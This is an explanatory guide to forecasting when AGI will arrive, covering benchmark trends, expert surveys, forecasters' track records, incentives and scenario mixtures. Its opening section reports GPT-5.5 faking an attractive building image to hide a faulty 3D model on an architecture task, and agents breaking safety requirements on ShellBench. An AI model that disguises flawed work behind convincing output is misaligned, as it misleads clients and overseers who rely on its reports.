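If an AI succeeds half the time at a job that takes a person eight hours, and checking its work takes 15 minutes, the person spends an average of 4 hours 15 minutes checking the work and redoing the failures. That saves nearly half the time. If checking takes four hours, the AI saves no time, and if it takes six, using the AI adds two hours to the job.

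If nobody checks the AI's work, whether it is worth using depends on how long its mistakes take to fix. Suppose using it saves eight hours every time. At a 50% success rate, it is worthwhile only if the average mistake takes less than 16 hours to fix. If the average mistake takes a working month to fix, the success rate has to exceed 95%.

Checking is harder when bad work looks good. On an architecture project in the Remote Labor Index, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a building while its 3D model was still faulty. A client would have had to open the 3D model to notice. UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts* describes a similar problem on ShellBench, a test of personal errands involving emails, calendars and bills. About 10% of the attempts that generally produced the right result still broke at least one safety requirement.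 The agents were also inconsistent. GPT-6 Astra, which had the best score, passed all three identical runs on fewer than half of the tasks.

For some goals, failures hardly matter. Lewis gives the example of scientific breakthroughs, where any success rate would be transformative. OpenAI's agents fail more than half the time at tasks of two hours or more, yet the company's researchers value them highly. When researchers were asked what they would give up for three months to keep the agents, the median answer was 30% of their team's computing power and, in a separate question, 40% of its staff.

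### Converting a benchmark date

A forecaster can turn a date from a trend chart into a range of dates for an event at work in four steps:

1. Choose how long a real task, at what success rate, the event requires. The cost of checking and the cost of mistakes should determine the success rate.
2. Find when the benchmark trend reaches that length at that success rate.
3. Add the delay between the benchmark and real work, once with a constant gap and once with a growing one.
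4. Add time for kinds of work that AI does less well than the work in the data, and for any other conditions in the definition.

The table applies these steps to AGI as LEAP defines it, using the dates calculated from Naam's figures. The task lengths, the 80% success rate, the doubling times and the extra years are assumptions for the example.

| | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of real task required, at 80% success | Working month | Working year | Working year |
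| Benchmark reaches it | January 2028 | February 2029 | February 2029 |
| Doubling time on real work | 3.6 months | 5 months | 7.2 months |
| AI research work reaches it | July 2029 | February 2032 | July 2034 |
| Extra time for the slowest occupations and for a product within LEAP's cost limit | 1 year | 3 years | 10 years |
| AGI | July 2030 | February 2035 | July 2044 |

The benchmark dates are only 13 months apart, but the final dates span 14 years. Even the final dates depend on progress continuing without a major slowdown or a runaway acceleration, and the middle and late columns extend the trend well past the end of 2029, where the data give it little support. AGI could also arrive before July 2030 if developers found a good way to train AI on work that computers can't grade, because the gap might then shrink.

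The least certain number in the table is the extra ten years in the late column. A forecaster could replace that guess with a measurement if they had success rates from law firms, hospitals and accountancy practices in the same form as OpenAI's.

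## Using expert surveys and forecasters' track records

Trend data can't show how many extra years the slowest occupations will need, or how likely it is that AGI will never arrive. Several organisations survey experts on both questions. A date from one of these surveys depends heavily on who replied, when they replied and how the organisers phrased the question. Most groups of forecasters now have a track record, so a reader can see their past errors and partly correct for them.

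### Who answers

AI Impacts has run four rounds of its survey of researchers who recently published at leading AI venues since 2016. According to the *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the first three rounds asked nearly identical questions, so changes in the answers mostly reflect changes of opinion. The 50% date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was 2061 in the 2016 round, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024.

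Portfolio reports that, for the latest survey round, AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses of people who had published at any of six venues in 2023. It received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%, and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake.

LEAP has a standing panel that answers a new set of questions in each "wave". The 277 experts in LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) were 97 researchers at policy think tanks, 63 computer scientists, 60 economists and 57 people from industry. A "LEAP expert" is therefore more likely to study AI policy than to be a computer scientist. LEAP also asks the same questions of superforecasters (58 in that wave) and about a thousand members of the public.

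Anyone can enter a forecast on Metaculus and change it at any time. Its medians are the most up to date of the three, but they come from whoever chooses to take part.

| Survey | Date of answers | Who answered | Milestone | 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | December 2024 (published September 2026) | 1,580 AI researchers | HLMI | 2042 |
| AI Impacts | December 2024 (published September 2026) | 1,580 AI researchers | Machines able to take over every occupation | 2098 |
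| LEAP | April–May 2026 | Experts | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 (80% likely) | 2050 |
| LEAP | April–May 2026 | Superforecasters | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 (80% likely) | 2047 |
| Metaculus | 26 July 2026 | About 1,800 forecasters | Weakly general AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus | 26 July 2026 | About 1,900 forecasters | First general AI | October 2032 |

Much of the 70-year range comes from the differences between the milestones.

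### What distorts the answers

The 10% of researchers who replied to AI Impacts' email might think differently from the 90% who didn't. Grace and colleagues checked for this in the 2023 round and found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. That is reassuring, but people with strong views about AGI may still have been more likely to reply, because nobody knows the views of those who didn't.

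The invitation list creates another bias. AI Impacts thinks its sample probably contains too few people from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues it draws on. People at those companies have also seen unreleased models.

Small surveys have the same problems and more random error. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports on a survey of 103 AI researchers that the news site Cybernews ran online in October 2026. Of the respondents, 22.3% said AGI already existed, and another 24.3% expected it within two years. With so few respondents, chance alone could move the 22.3% by about eight percentage points either way. The survey also defined AGI more loosely than LEAP did, requiring only that AI match a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks.

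A survey can ask for the year by which HLMI is 50% likely, or for the chance of HLMI by a given year. People tend to imply later dates when they give probabilities for fixed years, although a consistent person would describe the same probability distribution in both cases. Sarma and colleagues estimate that this framing shifts dates by 10 to 15 years for a single definition. AI Impacts therefore uses both forms and combines the results. LEAP's AGI question asks for years, so its dates might have been later if it had asked for probabilities.

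A median also doesn't show how uncertain the experts are. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy et al., 2025) found that about half of the total variation in LEAP forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. If the experts' best guesses have a standard deviation of ten years, and each expert's own distribution does too, the combined standard deviation is √(10² + 10²), or about 14 years, because variances add. An interval based only on the spread of best guesses would be about 30% too narrow.

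Survey results become outdated quickly. When researchers answered AI Impacts' survey in December 2024, METR's time horizon for the new o1 model was about 40 minutes. When AI Impacts published their answers 21 months later, the time horizon for GPT-6 Astra was roughly 40 hours. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues still gave 2047 as the latest survey estimate for HLMI, although respondents had already moved it to 2042 in the then-unpublished December 2024 survey.

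Forecasters also copy one another, often without meaning to. They read the same charts and newsletters, and Metaculus usually shows visitors the current median. If each forecaster's error has variance *σ*² and any two errors have a correlation of *ρ*, then averaging *n* forecasts gives

Variance of the average's error = *σ*²(*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*n*)

If forecasts have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, the average of 1,580 of them has half the variance of a single forecast, the same as the average of two independent ones. Sarma and colleagues argue that forecast AGI dates have moved earlier across several independent methods, which strengthens the signal. The shared shift strengthens it only to the extent that the methods are independent, and surveys, prediction sites and trend models have all been reacting to the same new AI systems.

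### Forecasts that were too slow

In October 2026, Todd compared several groups' forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. The table contains some of his main examples, with the Forecasting Research Institute's own figures where it has published them. The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a contest for school pupils, and FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro are difficult tests of maths and programming, respectively.

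| Event | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| AI reaches IMO gold by 2025 | Superforecasters 2.3%, experts 8.6% (in 2022) | AI did so in July 2025 |
| Best score on the hard LiveCodeBench Pro problems in 2026 | Experts 14% (in late 2025) | At least 33%, soon after the survey closed |
| Longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 | Superforecasters 3.5 hours, experts 3.4, public 3 (in spring 2026) | 3 hours 6 minutes by 8 May |
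| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | Superforecasters $90 billion | $100 billion by July |
| Best FrontierMath score by the end of 2026 | Todd 32% (in August 2025) | 94% by September |
| AI solves a major open maths problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | AI researchers' median about 2054 (in December 2024) | OpenAI claimed one in September 2026, but full checking may take years |

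The IMO figures come from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, before ChatGPT came out. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* supports Todd's claim that superforecasters underestimated AI more than the other skilled groups did. Across the IMO and three other AI tests, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, while experts in the field gave them 24.6%.

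This difference is weaker evidence for the experts than it looks, because the same kind of language model succeeded on all four tests. The outcomes are therefore closer to one surprise than to four. One surprise of typical size favours the experts by only about 3 to 1, whereas multiplying the probabilities as if the four outcomes were independent would favour them by about 65 to 1. Across the tournament's 38 resolved questions, which included energy and weapons, the two groups were almost equally accurate.

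Todd's ranking also doesn't hold for newer forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that in LEAP's spring 2026 wave, the median superforecaster expected an 80% time horizon of eight hours by 2028, while the median expert expected it by 2030. Superforecasters also expected AGI earlier than experts did.

Most of Todd's other numbers agree with the institute's, with two small exceptions. He says AI reached a three-hour horizon in April, whereas METR added the model to its chart on 8 May, during the last days of the LEAP survey. He also gives 53% as the best LiveCodeBench Pro score at the end of 2025, whereas the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports 33%. A reader commented on that post that the hard set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. If Todd's figure comes from a set of the same size,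 the two scores differ by three problems. By either score, AI had already reached the level that the median expert expected for the end of 2030.

In forecasting time horizons, the median expert in effect made the mistake of extending the old trend two years after it had sped up. The best horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median forecast for the end of December was 3.4 hours. That is 1.2 doublings in 8.4 months, or one every seven months, which matches METR's original estimate for 2019 to early 2025. With the four-month doubling time that recent data suggest, the forecast would have been about 6.4 hours.

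Todd made a milder version of this mistake. In early 2025 he didn't know whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast a rate halfway between the two. He also treated a rise in a test score from 2% to 4% as a small step, although when a test is new it can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. He gave AI only a 7% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by December 2027.

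The 2054 date for a major maths problem looks odd next to the same survey's 2042 for HLMI, since machines that do every task better than people would also be better mathematicians. The dates don't strictly contradict each other, because the best human mathematicians have failed to solve these problems and somewhat better ones might fail too. But respondents probably judged the maths problem without considering their HLMI forecast. LEAP's experts were less pessimistic and gave a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to solve it, by 2040.

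Not all forecasters have consistently underestimated AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored forecasts for the end of 2025 from 421 people, most of them recruited through a newsletter about AI. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. On the four other benchmarks, they were almost exactly right on one, too low on two and too high on one. But even though half of them expected HLMI by 2030, they badly underestimated the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, expecting $16 billion when the total was $30.4 billion.

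### Forecasts that were too fast

Many past forecasts overestimated AI progress, although those from the past 18 months have mostly underestimated it.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Made in | Due | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Herbert Simon and Allen Newell | A computer will be world chess champion | 1958 | 1968 | A computer first beat the champion in a match in 1997 |
| Herbert Simon | Machines will be able to do any work a person can do | 1965 | 1985 | Still not true |
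| Geoffrey Hinton | AI will be better than radiologists, so hospitals should stop training them | 2016 | 2021, or 2026 at the latest | Hospitals were still hiring radiologists in 2025 |
| Elon Musk | Tesla will have a million robotaxis on the road | 2019 | 2020 | Tesla began a small service in one city in 2025 |
| Elon Musk | AI will be smarter than the smartest human | April 2024 | April 2026 | No system met even LEAP's AGI definition by then |
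| Dario Amodei | AI will write 90% of code | March 2025 | September 2025 | Many software teams were near this level in 2026 |

These forecasts came from experts. Simon and Newell had built some of the first AI programs, and Hinton later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks. Simon and Newell correctly predicted that a computer would become the best chess player, but they expected it to take ten years and it took 39. Simon's broader forecast suggests why experts in a new field expect progress too soon. His programs could already do things that people find hard, such as proving theorems in logic, and he assumed that the things people find easy would soon follow.

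In *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 dated predictions of human-level AI, going back to 1950. More than a third gave a date 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Experts' predictions were similar to those of non-experts, and predictions that had already failed were similar to those whose dates had not yet passed. A date about 20 years away is convenient for forecasters because it is soon enough to be interesting but late enough that nobody will check it during most of their careers.

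This is a good reason to distrust a lone prediction of "about 20 years", but it is weaker evidence against surveys. Armstrong and Sotala's predictors had mostly chosen to publish a date, whereas a survey also reaches people who would never have volunteered one. The HLMI date in AI Impacts' surveys moved 19 years earlier between 2016 and 2024, and the wait shrank from 45 years to 18. If researchers always said "20 years", the date would have moved eight years later over that period.

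Older surveys don't look absurd so far. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025) describes a survey from 2012 and 2013 in which experts gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by about 2040 to 2050. The newest medians, 2042 from AI Impacts and 2050 from LEAP, fall within that range, although the definitions differ. This agreement might mean the early respondents judged well, or that several groups of experts find the 2040s a comfortable answer.

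Company leaders currently give the earliest dates for AGI. Sarma and colleagues report that, as of early 2026, leaders of frontier laboratories put AGI one to four years away. Demis Hassabis's current date, 2028 or 2029, falls within that range. In March 2025, Anthropic told the American government to expect AI that matches Nobel Prize winners in most fields by late 2026 or early 2027, a forecast readers will soon be able to score. Todd's rule of thumb is that what company leaders predicted would happen in six months usually took six to 18 months. Amodei's forecast about code fits this rule reasonably well, judging by Narayanan's account of software teams.

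*AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario from April 2025, also predicted somewhat faster progress than occurred. In August 2026, the project judged that events had moved at 70–90% of the scenario's pace, which put the world two to five months behind it after 16 months. Because the lag was so small, Todd counts the scenario among the most accurate forecasts. It underestimated revenue, predicting that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

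There are two reasons not to extend this good result to the rest of the scenario. *AI 2027* was graded by the same people who wrote it, and they chose which comparisons to make. More importantly, the scenario's dramatic claims depend on AI research speeding up enormously during 2027, and its forecasts for 2025 and 2026 could be right even if that doesn't happen.

The forecasters who underestimated language models were too optimistic about technologies that need factories and construction. In the 2022 tournament, experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts expected machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air to remove 0.60 million tonnes that year and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but they removed 0.01 million. The underestimates of language models are therefore not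 a good reason to assume that experts also underestimate progress in robots or power stations.

### Forecasts of small economic effects

Todd and most of the forecasters he reviewed expected AI to have little effect on total employment or economic growth by now, and they were right. Swedroe's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect* summarises a survey of about 560 people, including economists and AI company employees, conducted between October 2025 and February 2026. Most of the economists (61%) expected moderate or rapid progress in AI by 2030, but the experts' median forecast for annual economic growth was 2.5%, close to the historical trend.

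These forecasts may stay accurate for a while even if AI improves very quickly, because employers take time to adopt it and much of their work is hard to automate. But the forecasts' accuracy is weak evidence of skill, because total employment and output rarely change much in two years, and anyone who predicted little change would have done equally well.

National totals can also hide changes in one part of the economy. At the 15 largest technology companies, people with up to a year of experience fell from 15% of new hires in 2023 to 7% in late 2025, according to LEAP's background data for a question on junior hiring. Some panellists attributed the low level of junior hiring to AI, and others to the wider economy.

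### From next year's benchmarks to 2050

In the 2022 tournament, forecasters with good short-run records disagreed about the long run, which makes such records less useful as a guide to long-run forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' short-run accuracy and their views on risks by 2100, including risks from AI. That result is about risk, not arrival dates, but Epoch AI found something similar for timelines. People who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted 2025 outcomes about as well as those who expected it later. The second group did slightly better, but the difference could be due to chance.

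A benchmark forecast tests only one of the beliefs behind an AGI date. Epoch AI contrasts Eli Lifland, who expects AGI soon, with Ege Erdil, who has argued for much longer timelines. They disagree mainly about how much benchmark scores reveal about progress towards AGI, not about how fast scores will rise, so both could predict next year's scores perfectly and still give AGI dates decades apart.

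Forecasters should change their minds somewhat when they get the scores wrong, and they have. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI existed, and a 20.5% chance that he would by 2050. In 2026, LEAP's superforecasters gave an overall chance of slightly more than 40% by 2050. The questions and the people differ, but a doubling in four years suggests that forecasters do revise their long-range forecasts after surprising results.

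LEAP's experts have changed their views less. The institute asked the same people in 2025 and 2026 how important AI would be in 2040, on Nate Silver's ten-level scale. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three quarters of all participants stayed within one level of their earlier answer. By the second survey, the institute had published results showing that both groups had underestimated AI.

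Simple forecasting methods are hard to beat over short horizons. Individual participants in the tournament failed to beat a formula that extended the current trend, or even one that assumed no change. The median of their forecasts was much more accurate, but still didn't beat the trend formula. Many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events, which suit such formulas. But extending the trend would also have beaten the experts' median on AI capabilities.

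AI systems are now good at short-run forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that one AI system now ranks above superforecasters on prediction-market questions, which often require judgement about unusual events. A forecaster can therefore get a good second opinion on an event due next year for almost nothing. Nobody has shown that AI systems or superforecasters can forecast reliably 20 years ahead.

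### Incentives and self-selection

Company leaders have money at stake when they talk about AGI timelines. Saying that AGI is close may attract investors and staff, so the claim is weaker evidence from them than from someone with nothing to gain. How much weaker depends on how likely they would be to say it if AGI weren't close. Suppose an executive would predict AGI within five years nine times out of ten if it were that close, and six times out of ten if it weren't. The prediction multiplies the odds by only 1.5, so a listener who began at 20% should move to 27%. If the executive would make the prediction only one time in ten when AGI wasn't that close, the listener should move to 69%.

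An incentive is therefore a reason to give a statement less weight, not to believe its opposite. Leaders also know things that outsiders don't, and their recent record on AI capabilities is better than the superforecasters'. Statements that commit them to something checkable are the safest to rely on. In October 2025, Sam Altman set OpenAI the goal of having an automated research intern by September 2026, and OpenAI announced that month that it had one. This counts in Altman's favour, but OpenAI both defined the goal and judged whether it had been met.

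Ordinary employees of AI companies own shares in their employer and have colleagues who think as they do. They also often joined because they already believed that AI would soon be very important. Surveying a thousand of them wouldn't remove the resulting bias, since it affects them all.

Safety researchers are a similarly selected group. People who expect dangerous AI in 2030 have more reason to enter the field than people who expect it in 2080, and warnings of an early date may bring the field money and attention. Epoch AI's respondents came largely from this field. Three quarters of them put the chance that HLMI would lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction, above 10%.

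Sceptics have incentives too. A professor whose career rests on a different approach to AI has a reason to think that language models will fail, and a commentator with a sceptical readership will lose readers by changing sides. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict AI's recent progress in mathematics. Todd recalls that Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". Marcus's record should affect how much weight we give to predictions he makes without supporting arguments, but his objections to METR's methods deserve an answer regardless.

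Todd isn't neutral either. He argued in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, and his review supports that view by finding that nearly everyone underestimated the pace of AI progress. The review includes his own misses, which counts in its favor. But the questions he scored are mostly about benchmarks and revenue, where AI has done best.

80,000 Hours reviewed five groups and concluded that none is especially reliable and that each has different weaknesses. Company staff and sceptical academics are unlikely to share the same bias, so agreement between them is stronger evidence than agreement within either group.

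### Correcting a survey without over-correcting

The simplest way to correct a survey known to be too slow is to shorten the wait that it implies. Let *f* be how many times faster progress has been than the group expected, and *s* the share of the wait that depends on this kind of progress. Then

Corrected wait = original wait × (1 − *s* + *s*/*f*)

Forecasts by LEAP's experts implied a doubling time of seven months when the recent one was about four, so *f* is 1.75. The value of *s* is harder to choose. Setting it to 1 assumes that everything between today's AI and AGI, including adapting AI to messy work and bringing its cost within LEAP's limit, will go 1.75 times as fast as the experts think, while setting it to 0 assumes that their mistake about benchmarks has no bearing on AGI. The running example assumes one half.

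The table uses LEAP's overall chances of AGI: 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. It assumes that the probability starts at zero in May 2026 and rises evenly between these points.

| Correction | By the end of 2030 | By the end of 2035 | By the end of 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (*s* = 0) | 7% | 14% | 40% |
| Half (*s* = ½) | 9% | 18% | 49% |
| Full (*s* = 1) | 12% | 26% | 62% |

Even the full correction leaves the 2030 figure at 12%, far below the AI Futures forecasters' estimate. The experts' error about how fast AI would progress on benchmarks is therefore too small to explain the disagreement, most of which must be about what happens after AI has mastered them.

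A few rules help with deciding how far to defer:

- For a measurable quantity in the next year or two, start from the trend, and let experts change the forecast only if they name a reason for the trend to break.
- For AGI in 2035 or 2050, give a broad survey more weight than any individual, including a famous one. Use the whole distribution instead of the median date.
- Correct only for an error that someone has measured, in the field where they measured it. The record justifies expecting faster progress on maths and coding tests than LEAP's experts do, but not larger effects on employment.
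- Apply a correction once. The table above already uses the recent trend, so a forecaster who later combines it with a trend forecast should treat the two as overlapping evidence. If the next LEAP wave gives much earlier dates, the panel has begun to correct itself and the formula needs a new *f*.
- Stretch company leaders' dates using their record. Todd's rule multiplies the wait by between one and three, which would turn "two years" into two to six. He derived it from short forecasts, so it may be too kind to longer ones.
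- Someone new to the subject whose probability falls outside the range of all these groups should be able to name the fact that the groups have missed. If they can't, they should move back inside the range.

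## Combining the evidence into probabilities

For the end of 2035, the running example so far has a base rate of 5%, a LEAP figure of 14% to 26% depending on the correction, and a trend calculation whose middle case reaches AGI in February 2035. Averaging these numbers would hide the reason they differ, which is that each relies on a different view of what happens next. A scenario mixture makes those views explicit. The forecaster describes a few futures that don't overlap and together cover everything, gives each a weight, and estimates the chance of AGI within each one:

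P(AGI by a date) = sum over all scenarios of (weight × P(AGI by that date in that scenario))

### Building the mixture

The example uses four scenarios. All the weights and chances are assumptions, but most of the chances have some connection to earlier results.

- **Acceleration.** AI keeps speeding up AI research, and progress gets faster. Even without acceleration, the early case in the conversion from test scores to real work reached AGI in July 2030, so 60% by the end of 2030 is reasonable. The other 40% allows for occupations where AI is slow to improve and for systems that cost too much to meet LEAP's definition.
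- **Lagging work.** The trend continues, but ordinary work lags behind the benchmarks. The conversion gave July 2030, February 2035 and July 2044 as early, middle and late dates, which fit chances of 15%, 50% and 85%.
- **Slowdown.** Money, electricity or a political decision limits the inputs, and the trend bends. Halving the rate of progress would double the wait for each of those three dates, moving them to about 2034, 2043 and 2062. Some slowdowns would be deeper, so the chances are 3%, 12% and 45%.
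- **Missing piece.** AI lacks something essential that more computing power and better training don't supply, such as the ability to learn a job by doing it. Trends are then little help, so the chances of 1%, 4% and 15% stay close to the base rates of 2%, 5% and 10%.

In the table, the number after each arrow is the weight multiplied by the chance, in percentage points.

| Scenario | Weight | AGI by end of 2030 | By end of 2035 | By end of 2050 |
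|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceleration | 30% | 60% → 18.0 | 85% → 25.5 | 95% → 28.5 |
| Lagging work | 35% | 15% → 5.3 | 50% → 17.5 | 85% → 29.8 |
| Slowdown | 25% | 3% → 0.8 | 12% → 3.0 | 45% → 11.3 |
| Missing piece | 10% | 1% → 0.1 | 4% → 0.4 | 15% → 1.5 |
| **Mixture** | 100% | **24%** | **46%** | **71%** |

The forecaster has to define the scenarios by their causes, not by when AGI arrives. If "acceleration" meant only that AGI came soon, its 60% would be true by definition, and choosing the scenario's weight would amount to guessing the answer.

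A mixture also lets a forecaster account for doubts about a model. In 2023, Epoch AI built a model that extrapolated historical trends, and its default inputs gave a 70% chance of transformative AI by 2050. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* notes that this output wasn't the considered view of Epoch's staff. A forecaster who thinks there is only a 60% chance that such a model's assumptions hold can give it 60% of the weight and divide the rest among futures in which they fail.

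### What happens with other weights

A more sceptical forecaster might keep the chances in the table but change the weights to 10%, 30%, 35% and 25%, which would give results of 12%, 29% and 55%.

The 2030 figure halves because three quarters of the original 24% came from the acceleration scenario. Studying whether AI research feedback will last would therefore improve the 2030 estimate most. Refining the missing-piece scenario would matter little, since raising the 2030 probability within that scenario from 1% to 5% adds less than half a percentage point to the total.

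The acceleration and lagging-work scenarios give nearly the same chance of AGI by 2050, so the forecaster's probability for that date depends much more on how much weight the other two scenarios get than on how the rest is divided between these two. If the probability rises evenly between the dates in the table, the median date is early 2038 with the original weights and spring 2048 with the sceptical ones. Two people can therefore agree about what would happen in every scenario and still give median dates ten years apart because they weight the scenarios differently.

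The mixture can also reveal disagreements that different weights can't explain. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, recently raised his probability of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65%, according to the business news site Inc. Russia. No set of weights in the example can produce 65% even by the end of 2030, because the most favourable scenario gives only 60%. Either Legg's definition of AGI must be easier to meet than LEAP's, or he must expect much faster progress within the acceleration scenario.

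### Why averaging dates misleads

Averaging the scenarios' median dates makes the forecast depend heavily on guesses. The acceleration scenario has a median in 2030 and the lagging-work scenario one at the end of 2035, but the other two don't reach 50% by 2050, so the forecaster has to make up later dates for them. With 2055 for the slowdown and 2200 for the missing piece, the weighted average is 2055. Changing 2200 to 2500 moves it to 2085, although nobody has a basis for choosing between those two dates and the scenario has only a tenth of the weight. If AGI might never arrive in that scenario, the average doesn't exist. The mixture's median stays in 2038 in all these cases.

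Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed AI Impacts' 2023 survey. Among the researchers who had stated how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance that machines could do every occupation, the median answer was 70 years, but the mean was about 784,000 years because a few people had entered enormous numbers. A single respondent can't distort an average of probabilities in this way, because a probability can't go above 100%.

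Adamczewski describes an alternative to the ordinary average, the geometric mean of odds, which gives more influence to extreme forecasts. The ordinary average of 1% and 10% is 5.5%, and the average of 0.1% and 10% is barely lower, at 5.05%. The geometric mean of odds is 3.2% for the first pair and 1.0% for the second. The geometric mean can be a sensible way to combine several people's opinions about one event, if the person who said 0.1% had good grounds for it.

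Only one of the four scenarios will happen, so the rules of probability require combining their figures with an ordinary weighted average. The geometric method would wrongly lower the example's 2030 figure from 24% to 14%, because it would treat the missing-piece scenario's 1% as evidence against the acceleration scenario's 60%, even though each figure applies only if its own scenario comes true.

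### Checking the result

A forecast for a distant date can look reasonable until someone converts it into a chance per year. If the cumulative probability rises from *P*₁ to *P*₂ over *n* years, the average chance in each year, assuming AGI hasn't arrived yet, is

1 − ((1 − *P*₂)/(1 − *P*₁))^(1/*n*)

| Period | Original weights | Sceptical weights | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027–2030 | 6.7% | 3.1% | 0.5% |
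| 2031–2035 | 6.7% | 4.2% | 0.6% |
| 2036–2050 | 4.0% | 3.0% | 0.4% |

The forecaster should ask whether they believe each of these. Someone who thinks AGI has only a 2% chance of arriving in 2027 needs about 8% a year from 2028 to 2030 to reach 24%. If that seems too high, the 24% is too high as well.

The yearly chance of AGI falls after 2035, even though AI keeps improving in most of the scenarios, because if AGI hasn't arrived by then, the world is probably not in one of the faster scenarios. The slowdown and missing piece scenarios start with 35% of the weight but make up about 59% of the cases in which AGI hasn't arrived by the end of 2035.

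The mixture's original weights imply yearly chances 11 to 13 times the base rate in all three periods. Such a high multiple is easier to defend for 2027–2030, where forecasters can cite trends, than for the 2040s. If the yearly chance after 2035 were 2% instead of 4%, the 2050 figure would fall from 71% to 60%. A forecaster persuaded by this should keep the weights and lower the 2050 chances for lagging work and slowdown, which supply most of the probability added after 2035. The example keeps 71%, but it is the least secure of the three figures.

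The mixture leaves 29% for dates after 2050, some of which must go to "after 2100 or never". In the LEAP survey, about a third of the probability that remained after 2050 also remained after 2100. Applying that proportion here would put about 10% on "after 2100 or never". Continuing a 4% annual chance of arrival until 2100 would leave less than 4%, which is hard to reconcile with a 10% weight on a missing piece that has an 85% chance of still being missing in 2050.

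The surveys give lower probabilities than the mixture at every date. LEAP's experts imply 7%, 14% and 40%, or 9%, 18% and 49% with the half correction for their underestimates of benchmark progress. The AI Futures forecasters are far higher, with a 35–65% chance of a similar event before 2028. The mixture's 24% for 2030 is therefore within the range of informed opinion, but its figure for 2035 is much higher than LEAP's. That gap comes mostly from giving AGI an even chance by 2035 in the lagging-work scenario and from putting 30% on acceleration. A forecaster who can't defend those two choices should move towards LEAP's figures. Averaging the mixture equally with LEAP's uncorrected figures gives about 16%, 30% and 56%, close to the results with the sceptical weights.

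However, a survey median is a rough point of comparison because researchers disagree widely. In Adamczewski's reanalysis, the median researcher gave a 20% chance that machines would be able to do all tasks or occupations by 2048. A quarter of researchers gave less than 1%, and another quarter gave more than 60%.

### One piece of evidence counted twice

Suppose a forecaster considers only acceleration and slowdown, and starts by thinking them equally likely. METR's time horizons have risen quickly, which the forecaster judges three times as likely under acceleration as under slowdown. Epoch's index has also risen quickly, and that seems three times as likely too. Multiplying the two ratios gives odds of 9 to 1 for acceleration, or 90%. But the two measures aren't independent. If Epoch's index adds no information beyond METR's time horizons, the odds are 3 to 1, or 75%.

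Most cases are somewhere in between. The right multiplier for the second chart depends on how surprising its result would be to someone who had already seen the first. If fast growth on Epoch's index was nearly certain under every scenario once METR's horizons had risen, that growth adds almost no evidence.

Surveys overlap with the trend charts too, since the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's panel about METR's time horizons and AGI in the same wave. The same evidence can also enter one mixture twice. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled is a reason to give the acceleration scenario more weight. It is also a reason to expect AGI earlier within that scenario, but only if the 60% didn't already assume a speed-up of that size. Writing down each piece of evidence with the number it changed makes such repeats easy to find.

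### People's ranges are too narrow

Arithmetic checks can't detect overconfidence, since a forecaster can be consistent and still be far too sure. Psychologists and decision researchers have studied overconfidence by asking people to give ranges for quantities the researchers could look up.

*A progress report on the training of probability assessors* (Alpert and Raiffa, 2013; first published in 1969) used a method called direct fractile assessment. A person names the value they think the true answer has a 25% chance of falling below, then the value for 75%, and so on. Half of the true answers should fall between those two values, but only a third did, according to *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50% subjective probability ranges* (2025).

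Ranges meant to be nearly certain did even worse. *Calibration of probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 2013) reviewed the research up to 1980. According to its abstract, reproduced in Daily Speculations' *Calibration of Probabilities* (2023), 20% to 50% of true values fell outside ranges that should have missed only 2%. The reviewers also found that overconfidence grew with the difficulty of the task, which is a concern for anyone forecasting AGI.

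If errors follow a bell curve, a range that catches a third of the answers has to be about 1.6 times as wide to catch half. The 98% ranges would have needed to be 1.8 to 3.4 times as wide to catch 98%. So people underestimate extreme outcomes more than they underestimate ordinary errors.

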